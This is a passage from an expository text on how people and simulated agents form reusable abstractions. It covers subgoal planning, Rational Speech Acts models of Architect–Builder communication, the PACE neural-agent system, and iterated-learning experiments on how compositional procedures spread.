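This depends on the fact that choosing subgoals also takes computation. In Binder and colleagues' simulations, a planner that looked two subgoals ahead evaluated an average of 1,141 possible subgoals per tower. Searching for individual block placements without subgoals took only about 81 states for the smallest third of towers, but about 110,000 for the largest third, where subgoals are much more likely to be worth the computation needed to choose them.

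In the eight-step example, using the halfway place as a subgoal means checking 6,399 fewer sequences. Suppose that choosing and remembering it takes as much effort as walking one extra step. If checking a sequence takes a person as much effort as 0.01 steps, the subgoal saves the equivalent of about 64 steps, so it is worth using. If checking a sequence takes a machine only 0.0001 steps' worth of effort, the subgoal saves about 0.64 steps, and the machine does better to plan the whole route at once. Both would walk through the same door, but only the person would have "get to the door" as a unit. The machine might have no such unit unless its designers supplied it.

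The difference should matter most for tasks of intermediate length, because the number of sequences to search grows so quickly with length. With three options per step, a planner that can search 10,000 times as many sequences with the same effort can look only about eight steps further. On a 16-step route, a subgoal at the halfway point would save searching about 43 million sequences, a saving still worth about 4,300 steps to this machine. Subgoals would therefore be worthwhile for it on long tasks too, perhaps at the same bottlenecks people use but with larger units between them.

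A machine might also learn to favour bottlenecks without doing any search. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained small neural networks to produce shortest routes through the 30 networks of locations from Correa and colleagues' experiment, and through larger ones. When several routes were equally short, the training examples included each equally often, but the neural networks still came to prefer routes through locations with high betweenness. Neural networks trained on random walks did not develop this preference. It peaked early in training and then weakened as the neural networks mastered more routes.

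An agent can, however, prefer a route through a bottleneck without dividing the task there. Li and McClelland checked whether one type of neural network, which could fill in the locations along a route in any order, started with the subgoals that people choose. It tended to fill in the high-betweenness locations partway through rather than first.

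## When a new abstraction enters the shared language

A subgoal can stay private, but a chunk that appears in an instruction has to be understood by both people. An Architect who has begun to see a tower as a "long C" can describe it in two words, at the risk that the Builder will put the blocks in the wrong places. Describing every block is slower but safer. Preferences for short descriptions and for planning that takes little computation can explain why the Architect has the chunk, but when to name it also depends on what the Architect expects the Builder to understand.

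### How a speaker allows for the listener

The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, treats a conversation as people reasoning about each other. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what each message can mean and guesses among the possibilities. A speaker chooses messages that would lead this listener to the intended meaning. A more sophisticated listener interprets a message by considering why a speaker would have chosen it.

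Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, write the speaker's choice as

P(*u* | *t*) ∝ exp(*α* · *U*(*u*; *t*)).

Here *t* is what the speaker wants to convey, *u* is a message, and *U* is the message's utility. In the simplest case, *U* is ln P_L(*t* | *u*), the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener picks *t* after hearing *u*. The parameter *α* sets how consistently the speaker chooses the message with the highest utility. At *α* = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the speaker almost always chooses that message.

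Suppose the target is either a C-shaped or an L-shaped tower, and the Architect can say only "C" or "flat base", which is true of both towers. The literal listener picks the C tower with probability 1 after "C" and 1/2 after "flat base". With *α* = 1, an Architect who wants the C tower therefore says "C" two-thirds of the time. An Architect who wants the L tower has to say "flat base". A Builder who knows all this and hears "flat base" assigns a 75 percent probability to the L tower, because the Architect would probably have said "C" for the C tower.

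In the 2021 paper on block towers, the same equation has a minus sign, exp(−*α* · *U*). Taken literally, this would reverse the Architect's preferences. In the example, the Architect would choose "flat base" for the C tower two-thirds of the time. It would prefer a false message even more strongly, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the extra minus sign would make that plus infinity. The sign is almost certainly a misprint. McCarthy and colleagues describe an Architect who prefers messages with higher utility, and their simulated Architects behave that way. The later model by Maeda and colleagues also has the positive sign.

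### When a shorter instruction is worth the risk

An Architect with chunks has two choices to make: how to divide the scene into instructions, and which words to use for them. McCarthy and colleagues combine these choices in one utility:

*U* = (1 − *β*) × Σ ln P_L(*tᵢ* | *u*) − *β* × length

The sum is over the instructions *tᵢ* in the chosen program, and the length is the number of instructions. The parameter *β* sets how much weight the Architect gives to brevity relative to being understood, from none at *β* = 0 to all of it at *β* = 1.

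Consider a scene of two four-block towers, leaving out hand movements. The Architect can give eight block instructions that the Builder is certain to understand, or use two tower words that the Builder understands with probability *p* each. Since ln 1 = 0, the block instructions have a utility of −8*β*. The tower words have a utility of 2(1 − *β*) ln *p* − 2*β*. The words are better when

ln *p* > −3*β* / (1 − *β*).

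The words are the better choice once *p* exceeds about 0.28 with *β* = 0.3, or about 0.72 with *β* = 0.1. With *β* = 0, they are the worse choice whenever *p* is below 1, and the two options are equal at *p* = 1.

The same threshold applies to each tower separately, so an Architect may name one tower and describe the other block by block. This mixture would fit the averages in the last round of the human experiment. The Architect also switches gradually around the threshold. With *β* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, an Architect with *α* = 1 would use the two words about 70 percent of the time when the only alternative is eight block instructions, and one with *α* = 5 would use them about 98 percent of the time.

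The size of the chunk also matters. If one word replaces *m* instructions that are certain to be understood, the word is worth using when *p* exceeds exp(−(*m* − 1)*β* / (1 − *β*)).

| What one word replaces | Threshold at *β* = 0.1 | Threshold at *β* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 instructions | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 4 instructions | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 8 instructions | 0.46 | 0.05 |

This is one possible reason Architects hardly ever named the corner that the L and C towers shared. They may have seen it as a unit but not named it, because a name for two blocks saves only one instruction, so it has to be fairly safe to be worth using. This could also explain why nobody named whole scenes. Once both towers have reliable names, a name for the scene replaces only two instructions, so its threshold is 0.65 rather than 0.05.

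The bottom row also shows a weakness in the formula. An Architect with *β* = 0.3 would risk a scene name that the Builder had only a 6 percent chance of understanding. The formula penalises a misunderstood word equally whether it stands for two blocks or eight, even though nobody in the experiment could move a block after placing it. A utility that penalised each misplaced block would make Architects more careful with large chunks.

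The thresholds also depend on how the Architect averages over its uncertainty about what the Builder takes a word to mean. The calculation above takes the logarithm of the Builder's overall chance of understanding a word. Hawkins and colleagues instead take the logarithm under each meaning the word might have for the listener, then average. With their method, a possible misunderstanding counts much more heavily against using the word. Suppose a Builder with the wrong meaning still has a 1 percent chance of building the right tower. With *β* = 0.3, the Architect should use the tower words only if it is at least 72 percent sure that the Builder has the right meaning. McCarthy and colleagues' description fits either method, so their value of *β* does not translate directly into a level of confidence.

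### Learning what a partner takes a word to mean

In the 2021 model, basic instructions such as "place a horizontal block" have fixed meanings, but the Architect at first considers every pairing of new words with new chunks equally likely. After watching what the Builder does, it updates by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of any pairing that predicted those actions.

Maeda and colleagues' version has five chunks and five expressions for them, which makes 5! = 120 possible *lexicons*, or complete pairings. Each starts with a probability of 1/120. A given expression has the intended meaning in 24 of these lexicons, so its chance of success is 1/5. If meanings are all-or-nothing and the Builder responds correctly to the first expression, only those 24 lexicons remain, and any other expression now has a 1/4 chance. The chance rises to 1/3 after two successes and 1/2 after three, and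 after four the fifth expression is certain to succeed. With four-block towers and *β* = 0.3, an Architect would want two confirmed expressions before risking a third.

An Architect who avoids a word learns nothing about it, so some randomness in the choice of message helps. With *α* = 1, an Architect choosing between four block instructions and a tower word with a 1/5 chance of producing the right tower would still try the word about 44 percent of the time. Most of those trials would produce the wrong tower.

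Describing the blocks before naming the tower, as people did, is safer, but the 2021 utility gives the Architect no reason to do so. It evaluates one scene at a time, and adding a name to a complete description makes the message longer without making it clearer. The name only helps later. A four-block tower that appears eight times takes 32 instructions without a name, but only 12 if the Architect describes and names it once and then uses the name. Maeda and colleagues' model comes closer to what people did. After a successful build, the Architect may send a second message that uses the chunk, and both partners then update their beliefs.

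When one partner misunderstands a new word, the two may also draw opposite lessons. Suppose an Architect says "zig" for the C tower and the Builder makes the L tower. The Builder learns that the Architect meant C, while the Architect learns that "zig" means L to the Builder. If both adapt fully, they swap meanings and still disagree. Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs with two objects and two initially meaningless words. When the first attempt succeeded, both partners learned the same meaning and quickly settled on it. When it failed, later choices decided the outcome. Accuracy still rose over 30 trials in this model, whose agents gave recent events more weight than older ones.

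Hawkins and colleagues also explain why speakers hedge early on by combining descriptions. Suppose each of two descriptions has a 55 percent chance of meaning the right object to the listener and otherwise means the wrong one. Using one alone misleads the listener 45 percent of the time. Using both misleads the listener only when both point to the wrong object, which happens about 20 percent of the time. When they conflict, as they do in about half of cases, the simulated listener ignores them and guesses. The speaker accepts the guessing because a guess is much less harmful than a confident mistake. As the listener's responses make the meanings clearer, the second description no longer helps enough to justify a longer message. In the simulation, messages fell from an average of about 1.5 words to about one.

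This kind of learning applies mainly to one partner. In *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020) gave simulated agents separate beliefs about each partner and about the community. Speakers used shorter messages as they got to know a listener, then longer ones when a new listener arrived, because one person's understanding is weak evidence of the next person's. After several partners had understood the same short label, speakers became more willing to start with it when they met a new one. A speaker can therefore safely use a chunk's name with one colleague but not another, even if both have the chunk.

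### What the simulations reproduce

McCarthy and colleagues ran their simulated Architect and Builder twice on each human pair's sequence of scenes. Architects with *β* above 0.5 always used the shortest program. By the third round they had replaced nearly all block instructions with chunks, which led the Builder to make more mistakes. Architects with *β* = 0 kept describing blocks even when they had chunks for whole towers. Values in between produced a gradual shift like the one in people, and *β* = 0.3 matched best.

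The two extremes are more informative than the best match, showing that a library of tower chunks is not enough to produce tower language and that a strong preference for brevity produces it too readily. The value of 0.3 comes from fitting the model to the human data, and McCarthy and colleagues say only that intermediate values roughly reproduce the pattern. Artificial speakers trained in a different way also need rewards for both success and brevity. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding success alone made messages longer, while rewarding brevity alone made them less successful.

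Maeda and colleagues extended the utility to speech and gesture by giving each its own cost:

*U* = *βᵢ* × Σ ln P − *β*ᵤ × (cost of speech) − *β*ₕ × (cost of gesture)

The model also treats meaning as a matter of degree, which can explain why people often gave the same information in both words and gestures. If a clear phrase always identified the right place, a gesture that repeated it would only add effort. But suppose a phrase fits the intended place on a nine-place grid with a strength of 0.9 and each of the other eight with a strength of 0.1. A literal Builder would then choose the right place 0.9/1.7 = 53 percent of the time. Adding an equally reliable gesture multiplies the strengths and raises this to 0.81/0.89 = 91 percent. The model can also pair a gesture with a vague word such as "here", which on its own leaves all nine places equally likely.

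In the first set of simulations, which held each tower's position and orientation fixed, programs became shorter over four rounds. Using a chunk reduced the description of a tower from six symbols to two. The chunks were in the agents' language from the start, so these simulations concern when agents start using chunks, not how they acquire them.

The second set addressed the Architects who came to rely on gesture and those who gave it up. For the last round, the fitted cost weights for speech and gesture were 21.0 and 3.1 in the first group, and 6.2 and 10.2 in the second. The simulated choices closely matched the observed ones, but this was almost guaranteed. The data for each group were the shares of three kinds of message, which must add up to one, so the model had two adjustable weights to match only two independent numbers. The weights summarize how the groups differed, but they don't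 explain why the weight on gesture ended up low for some Architects and high for others. Maeda and colleagues mention tired arms and growing familiarity with the grid as possible reasons.

### A Builder that has to learn the chunk

McCarthy and colleagues proposed that an Architect should be unsure whether the Builder has the same chunks. In their simulation, however, both agents receive each new chunk at the same moment, so the Architect can be unsure only about which word goes with which chunk. A real Architect has to consider both uncertainties. If there is a 60 percent chance that the Builder treats the tower as a unit, and an 80 percent chance that a Builder who does will connect it with the right word, the word works only 48 percent of the time. Trying different words cannot raise that above 60 percent.

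*Towards Learning Abstractions via Reinforcement Learning* (Jergéus, Karlsson Oinonen and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network, the Architect, to build 11 targets by trial and error. The targets were three shapes in different positions on a small grid. Every extra message reduced the reward for finishing by 10 percent, and between rounds of practice the Architect could turn a common sequence of messages into a single new one. It needed 350,000 rounds of training to learn all the targets without new messages, 160,000 when it could invent them, and 17,500 when it had the best ones from the start. These figures seem to come from single runs. This study also left out the problem of misunderstanding, because the Builder understood every new message perfectly.

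PACE, the system that Thomas and colleagues built, removes this assumption. The Builder is a neural network that sees the current grid and a message and predicts what the grid should look like next. When the Architect introduces a chunk, the message for it means nothing to the Builder until training gives it a meaning. The system repeats three phases:

1. **Selection:** the Architect chooses one of the programs it has for each scene.
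2. **Communication:** the Architect's own neural network turns each instruction into a message, and the Builder tries to carry it out. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the Builder's errors.
3. **Abstraction:** after 40 passes through the training scenes, the Architect adds the sequence that would shorten its programs most and rewrites them where the new chunk fits. The old programs remain available.

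The scenes combine 31 letter-like shapes in ordered pairs on a 9 × 9 grid, which gives 961 scenes. Thomas and colleagues used 930 for training and kept 31 for testing, so the test scenes contained familiar shapes in new combinations.

The selection phase is a *bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to keep choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The Architect has to use what works while still trying options that might turn out better. It gives each instruction *a* a score *Q*(*a*), which estimates how often the Builder carries it out correctly. After each attempt, the score moves halfway towards 1 if the Builder succeeded and halfway towards 0 if not. The score of a whole program is

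*Q*(program) = ∏ 0.99 × *Q*(*aᵢ*).

Taking logarithms turns this into Σ ln *Q*(*aᵢ*) − 0.01 × length, the same trade-off as in the 2021 utility with a *β* of about 0.01. PACE's Architect is therefore far more cautious than one with *β* = 0.3. If the block instructions always work, it chooses the shorter program only when the word for a four-block tower has a *Q* above 0.99³, or about 0.97.

A new chunk starts with a score of 0, so at first the Architect uses it only when it picks a program at random. (The paper gives the probability of a random pick as 1 − *ε*, with *ε* = 0.1, which would make nine choices in ten random, but in the standard method it names, the probability is *ε*.) The score rises to 0.5 after one success, then to 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and passes 0.97 on the sixth success in a row. A single failure at that point halves the score, and the chunk needs five more successes to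 recover. Chunks that the Builder learns replace longer descriptions, while the others fall out of use without anyone deleting them.

### How short the messages became

Over 16 runs, the average program fell from 9.95 instructions per scene to 4.92 (± 0.20). Each scene has two shapes, so the average fell from about five instructions per shape to about two and a half, which means the agents still built many shapes from parts. In the final language, roughly 40 percent of the instructions the Architect used stood for one of the 31 shapes, and another 20 percent stood for parts of shapes. People in the block-tower experiment hardly ever named parts, but they had only three towers to describe. PACE's shapes shared many parts, so names for parts were useful in far more scenes.

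Thomas and colleagues compared PACE with a "greedy" version that always used the shortest program. Its messages became shorter than PACE's, but its accuracy dropped sharply whenever it introduced a chunk. At first the agents recovered almost completely each time, but later they stopped recovering and communication got steadily worse. This version resembles the 2021 Architects with a high *β*, except that misunderstandings build up because the Architect adds new chunks before the Builder has mastered the old ones.

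The starting score matters for a similar reason. Thomas and colleagues tried a score of 1 instead of 0 for a common chunk made of two stacked upright blocks, and the pairs that started at 1 lost considerably more reward while they learned it. The Architect chooses programs for all the training scenes before it updates any scores, so it uses a chunk that starts at 1 in almost every scene where the chunk fits, and the Builder fails in all of them. Starting at 0 lets the Builder practise on a small share of the scenes. The result comes from one chunk early in training, so it is not clear how pessimistic an Architect should be about a rare chunk, which gets little practice anyway.

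The Builder learned only some of the chunks the Architect proposed. The stacked upright blocks stayed in the language. A larger chunk shaped like an H on its side, which was less than one-twentieth as common, dropped out after a trial period. To test this more systematically, Thomas and colleagues stopped at each stage of training, tried out many candidate chunks one at a time, and checked which ones the agents still used after further practice. The agents adopted nearly all of them when the language was small, and fewer and fewer as it grew.

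### Vocabulary size against message length

The simplified building task, in which six different scenes each appear twice, also shows why later chunks bring less benefit.

| Terms in the language | Number of terms | Average instructions per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of block | 2 | 8 |
| Blocks and one tower | 3 | 6 |
| Blocks and two towers | 4 | 4 |
| Blocks and three towers | 5 | 2 |
| Blocks, three towers and one scene | 6 | 1.83 |
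| Blocks and six scenes | 8 | 1 |
| Blocks, three towers and six scenes | 11 | 1 |

Each tower name saves an average of two instructions per scene. The first scene name saves an average of only a sixth of an instruction, because it applies to two scenes out of twelve and replaces two words in each. The Builder also gets a quarter as many chances to learn it as to learn a tower name. The last language in the table is inefficient because another one has equally short messages with three fewer terms. Economists use the term *Pareto frontier* for the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, which here means the languages that can't have shorter messages without more terms, or fewer terms without longer messages.

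In *Efficiency, learnability, and structure in recursive systems of communication*, Silvi (2026) connects this trade-off to research on number words. Mandarin has separate words for one to ten and combines them to make the other numbers up to 99. A language with 99 unrelated words could express each of these numbers in a single word, but speakers would have to learn them all. Both systems can express every number exactly, just as two kinds of block are enough to describe every scene in PACE, so the choice is between a large vocabulary and long messages.

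Thomas and colleagues found that as the language grew, the chunks that became hardest to introduce were those that would have left it further from the frontier. They conclude that more efficient languages are easier to learn. Frequency could explain much of this, since a common chunk both shortens more messages and gives the Builder more practice. The scoring rule also has an effect, because the Architect prefers a chunk that replaces two instructions only once it scores above 0.99. Even if the Builder understood such a chunk 98 percent of the time, it would fall out of regular use. To separate these influences, an experimenter could give the Builder equal practice with every chunk and test whether some were still harder to learn.

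Silvi also writes that PACE's language settles after it gains a number of new terms, as people's does. The evidence for people is weaker on this point, because the pairs in the block-tower experiment were still shifting towards tower names when it ended.

### What PACE still takes for granted

In PACE, a limited vocabulary emerges from the interaction between the agents. The Architect is not penalized for adding a chunk, and its network has room for 30 different messages, more than the 22 terms that 20 rounds of abstraction could produce. But the researchers supply much of what a human pair has to work out. Each instruction includes a position, so the agents never have to learn how to say where a block or a chunk goes. The Architect also starts with one complete program for every training scene. The order of the blocks in those programs determines which are adjacent, and so which sequences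 can become chunks.

Training also gives the agents more information than people get. After every instruction, the system compares the Builder's predicted grid with the correct one and uses the difference to adjust both networks, including the one that produces the Architect's messages. A human Architect can see a misplaced block but can't trace the error through the Builder's mind to learn how to change the wording. PACE also needs much more practice than people do. Its 20 rounds of 40 passes through 930 scenes add up to 744,000 scenes, whereas many human pairs had begun to use tower names by their twelfth scene.

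Finally, only the Architect proposes chunks. If the Builder fails to learn one, the Architect eventually drops it, but the Builder cannot suggest a different way to divide the tower. The Builder also starts with no chunks of its own. In the kitchen, this would be like pairing Anna with an assistant who had never made a sauce. The assistant might need many attempts to learn what Anna means by "roux" but, unlike Carla, would not already be sure that it means something else.

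## How compositional procedures spread from learner to learner

Anna's assistant may later train another assistant, who will learn the roux only from how the first assistant makes and describes it. Researchers call this *iterated learning*, in which each person learns from the output of someone who learned in the same way. A long chain of learners can change a routine far more than one pair would, because every learner forgets some details, fills in others and passes on the result.

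How a set of routines is built helps determine whether it survives. Suppose a kitchen makes twelve sauces, one for each combination of three thickeners and four liquids. In a compositional system, cooks combine seven routines, one for each thickener and each liquid. In a *holistic* system, every sauce has its own procedure, unrelated to the others. A trainee who sees six of the sauces, picked at random, has a 56 percent chance of meeting all seven compositional routines, which are enough to make all twelve sauces. In the holistic kitchen, the same trainee always has to invent the other six. The limited sample each learner sees is called the *bottleneck*.

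### Chains of learners with the same bias

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) calculated what happens in a chain of learners who all have the same prior and use Bayes' rule. Each learner sees data from the previous one, works out the posterior probability of each possible system, chooses a system and produces data for the next learner. In the simplest version, learners *sample*, choosing each system with a probability equal to its posterior.

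Suppose there are only two systems, one compositional and one holistic, and every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 for the compositional one. Each learner sees one piece of evidence, which points to the previous learner's system 80 percent of the time and to the other system 20 percent of the time. The posterior probability of the compositional system is then

- 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90 if the evidence points to it
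- 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37 if the evidence points to the holistic system.

After a compositional learner, the next learner is therefore compositional with a probability of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.37 ≈ 0.80. After a holistic learner, the probability is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37 ≈ 0.48. In the long run, the share *p* of compositional learners has to satisfy

*p* = 0.80*p* + 0.48(1 − *p*).

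Without rounding, the solution is 0.7, the same as the prior. If the first learner is holistic, the next four are compositional with probabilities of 0.48, 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69. If the first is compositional, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.73, 0.71 and 0.70.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that the same thing happens with any number of systems, as long as a chain can get from each system to every other. If one learner's system is a random draw from the prior, the data it produces are, on average, what the next learner expected to see. Averaging the posterior over those data gives back the prior:

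Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = P(*h*),

where *h* is a system and the sum is over all possible data *d*. The first learner's system affects the chain only once, but the prior affects it at every step. Better evidence slows the process without changing where it ends. In the example, each learner closes 68 percent of the remaining gap to 0.7. If the evidence were right 95 percent of the time, each would close only about 22 percent.

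The result also applies to a large population in which each newcomer learns from a random member, so 70 percent would end up with the compositional system. Two people from separate populations would then have the same system 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), only slightly more than the 50 percent expected if each had chosen by tossing a coin. When learners sample, a moderate shared bias produces only moderate agreement, even in long chains.

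### Learners who always pick the likeliest system

The outcome changes if learners always choose the system with the highest posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish point out that this is equivalent to choosing the system with the shortest description in a suitable code. A library learner that always stores the chunks that give the shortest total description is therefore also choosing the most probable system.

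Such learners don't always amplify a bias. In the example, a learner who sees evidence for the holistic system gives it a posterior of 0.63 and chooses it. Because every learner follows the evidence and errors go equally often in both directions, the chain spends half its time with each system, and the bias has no effect on the outcome.

The prior's influence returns when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose half the evidence fits both systems equally well, as when a trainee sees a sauce that both kitchens would make the same way. The learner then follows the prior and chooses the compositional system. A holistic learner now has a compositional successor with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, while a compositional learner has a holistic successor with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The compositional share settles at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent. Very unreliable evidence raises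 the share further, because it never outweighs the prior.

| Evidence each learner sees | Compositional share, sampling | Compositional share, always picking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, never ambiguous | 70% | 50% |
| Ambiguous half the time, otherwise right 80% of the time | 70% | 86% |
| Right 65% of the time, never ambiguous | 70% | 100% |

In the middle row, any prior between 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same 86 percent. A procedure that nearly everyone in a community follows may therefore reflect only a slight preference for it.

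*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives a larger example. Its model has four meanings that each take one of four forms, much as four verbs might each take one of four past-tense endings. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible languages, four are completely regular, with the same form for every meaning. Learners slightly prefer regularity, always pick the most likely language and see examples that are right 95 percent of the time. The paper gives the probability of a single language of each type. Multiplying that by the number of languages of the type gives the shares in the middle column below. The same figures can be used to calculate how often two separate chains would end up with the same language.

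| | Completely regular | Two chains have the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 examples per learner | 58% | 9% |
| 6 examples per learner | 70% | 12% |
| 3 examples per learner | 84% | 18% |

Languages become more regular as the bottleneck tightens. But two chains are much more likely to both produce regular languages than to produce the same one, because the prior gives the four regular languages equal probability. For procedures, this suggests that separate kitchens could all come to build sauces from reusable parts and still divide the recipes at different points.

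When Dowman and colleagues also made some meanings more common than others, the common ones were more often irregular. Learners encounter a frequent exception often enough to learn it, but they have to work out a rare form from the general rule. Similarly, a kitchen might keep an odd method for the sauce it serves every night while making its rarer sauces from standard parts.

### When learners have different biases

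Real learners don't all have the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) simulated chains in which people learn how often to apply a grammatical rule. Half the learners had a strong bias against the rule and expected 9 percent of sentences to follow it, while the other half had a weak bias in its favour and expected 67 percent. The chains settled at 27 percent, below the average expectation of 38 percent.

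The difference comes from how much each learner changes in response to evidence. A learner with the strong bias behaves as if she had already heard eleven sentences, one of which followed the rule, and a learner with the weak bias as if he had heard three, two of which followed it. Each then hears ten real sentences, which easily outweigh three imaginary ones but not eleven. In the mixed chains, the weakly biased learners applied the rule only 36 percent of the time, while the strongly biased ones rose only to 17.5 percent.

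A procedure that spreads through a mixed group may therefore mostly reflect the preferences of its least flexible members. If Carla insists on her way of dividing a béchamel recipe into steps and the trainees have no firm views, the kitchen will probably adopt hers, even if most people slightly prefer Anna's.

### Why structure needs both learning and communication

Ease of learning does not by itself produce a useful system. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews two experiments that show why. In 2008, Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people random labels for 27 scenes, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. Each person learned the labels for about half of the scenes and then labelled all of them, and those answers became the training material for the next person. The researchers ran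 four chains of ten people.

The labels became easier to learn mainly because people dropped most of them. Some final languages had as few as two words for all 27 scenes. The remaining words divided the scenes systematically, for instance by movement, but didn't distinguish red shapes from blue ones.

In 2015, Kirby, Monica Tamariz and Smith added communication to the experiment. Two people learned the same labels and then took turns naming a scene for the other to pick out. The next pair learned the labels that one of them had used last. The twelve scenes combined three shapes with four textures, and languages emerged in which one part of a label gave the shape and the other gave the texture. Three parts for shape and four for texture were enough to name all twelve scenes, just as seven parts are enough for the twelve sauces.

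The researchers also kept some pairs together without adding new learners. Those pairs largely kept the random labels they started with. They could tell the scenes apart and had plenty of time to memorise the labels, so they had little reason to change them. If the same is true of procedures, a stable team can work well with routines that outsiders don't understand, while a team with frequent newcomers has more to gain from routines built from reusable parts.

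People who take part in such experiments already speak compositional languages, so they may have brought the structure with them. To test whether structure could arise without this, the 2015 study also simulated learners that had only a general preference for short descriptions and avoided ambiguous labels when communicating. The simulations gave the same three results as the experiments: one word for everything when the language was only passed to new learners, unrelated words when it was only used to communicate, and compositional labels when it was both passed on and used. This shows that a preference for short descriptions can produce the structure when learners also communicate, though the human participants may still have relied on habits from English.

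The bottleneck also has to make learners reconstruct what they pass on. In another experiment Kirby describes, people copied an abstract drawing and passed their copy on. Drawings became simpler over a chain when people drew from memory, but not when the original stayed in view. A recipe on the kitchen wall might preserve a clumsy procedure for years because nobody has to rebuild it from memory.

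### Sequences of actions in a chain

Chains of learners affect sequences of actions much as they affect labels. In a version of the electronic game Simon, players watch a sequence of twelve coloured flashes and then tap the colours in the same order. The first player in each chain copied 60 random sequences, and each player's attempts became the next player's targets. Kirby reports that the sequences came to share chunks and grew easier to repeat. New players then found a mixture of sequences from different chains harder to repeat than a set from a single chain. The chunks mainly helped players who met them repeatedly, so each chain had in effect developed its own set of chunks.

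A player who kept repeating her own sequences might also simplify them without help from other learners. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission*, therefore compared chains of ten people with individuals who worked alone for ten rounds. Unknowingly, these individuals received their own attempts from the previous round. The comparison was run twice, with 300 students in total. Nakata and Takezawa measured structure with an algorithm that repeatedly replaces recurring pairs of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol, much as a library learner builds chunks from smaller chunks. It can find, for example, that a sequence consists of "red, yellow" twice followed by "red, blue, yellow, green" twice.

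Sequences became more structured for both chains and individuals, but more so for chains. By the tenth round, the researchers' statistical model predicted that sequences would typically have two levels of chunks for chains and one for individuals. The individuals nevertheless repeated their sequences more accurately. Nakata and Takezawa suggest that a person can keep a pattern that only she finds memorable, whereas a pattern in a chain has to suit many people. On this account, passing a routine through different people selects for patterns that fit the biases they share.

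Other explanations are possible. Since the individuals made fewer mistakes, their sequences had fewer opportunities to change. They also worked with 30 sequences instead of 60, and they may have grown tired over 300 trials each. Nakata and Takezawa propose testing chains of five people, whose results should fall between those of the two conditions if the variety of learners explains the difference.

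In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017), 80 students in eight chains tried to remember 15 strings of consonants in what they believed was an ordinary memory test. The average number of strings recalled correctly rose from 3.5 in the first generation to 7.9 in the tenth, although the strings did not get shorter. A measure of how much people reused two- and three-letter chunks rose from 0.17 to 0.66. The researchers swapped the letters for others between participants, so familiar acronyms and typing habits could not explain the increase.

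Although nobody in this experiment communicated, the strings did not collapse into a few easy ones the way the labels did in 2008. This is probably because Cornish and colleagues required all 15 strings to be different, which prevented people from simplifying everything into one item. Communication had the same effect in the 2015 experiment. Real procedures face a similar constraint. For example, a kitchen has to make different dishes, so it cannot make its menu easier to learn by using one recipe for every order.

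None of these sequences had a goal, so a player who tapped the wrong colour just passed on a different sequence. A real procedure can fail, as when a cook leaves out the flour and doesn't get a roux, but a learner can also use its purpose to work out missing steps. In *Downloading Culture.zip*, Kleiman-Weiner, Sosa and colleagues model learning from others as working out a program, and compare learners who see only the program's input and output with learners who also see the steps in between. In their model, seeing the steps helps learners find the program faster, even from a single example, and people's judgments in two experiments changed in the ways the model predicted.

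Seeing the steps of a procedure helps a learner reproduce the right one. Suppose someone turns 3 into 12. They may have added nine, multiplied by four or doubled twice. If an observer sees 6 in between, doubling twice becomes much more plausible, and the observer can predict that 5 will become 20, not 14. However, a learner who copies every step may still leave some out when teaching others, as when a trainee cook copies every movement of making a béchamel but passes on a shortened version.

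### From one partner to a community

In the chains, each learner has one teacher and then leaves. People at work stay and meet new partners, so they have to judge whether a habit formed with one colleague will work with the next. The model by Hawkins and colleagues covers this case by giving each person separate beliefs about each partner and about the community. A partner's behaviour updates both, but beliefs about the partner change quickly during a conversation, while beliefs about the community change slowly and serve as the starting point with a stranger.

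A simpler calculation shows the logic. Suppose an Architect has no idea what share of colleagues would understand "long C" and considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After *k* different partners have all understood it, the probability that the next one will is

(*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2),

which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 for zero to three partners. Twenty successes with the same partner still tell the Architect about only one person, so the probability for a stranger stays at 2/3 even when the word is almost certain to work with that partner. In the earlier model with *β* = 0.1, a word for a four-block tower is worth using only when its chance of success is above 72 percent. This Architect would therefore describe the tower to the first two partners and name it to the third straight away.

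The Architect also has to remember how each partner learned the word. If every partner needed a full description first, their later success is no reason to expect a stranger to know it.

People treat new partners with this kind of caution. Hawkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark in which speakers repeatedly described the same figures to a listener. Their descriptions became much shorter over six rounds. When a new listener took over, the speakers returned to long descriptions and then shortened them again. In another study, by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, each member of a group of eight played a drawing game with the other seven in turn. They started afresh with their first few new partners, but later they began with drawings close to the ones that had worked before. Hawkins and colleagues consider the study's four groups too few to settle how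 this change happens.

In this model, what a person learns from earlier partners becomes the prior for the next one, whereas the prior in Griffiths and Kalish's chains is fixed from the start. Two strangers from the same workplace may therefore share a bias that neither had when they joined. The model was designed for words that refer to objects. To cover procedures, it would also need beliefs about whether strangers have the chunk.

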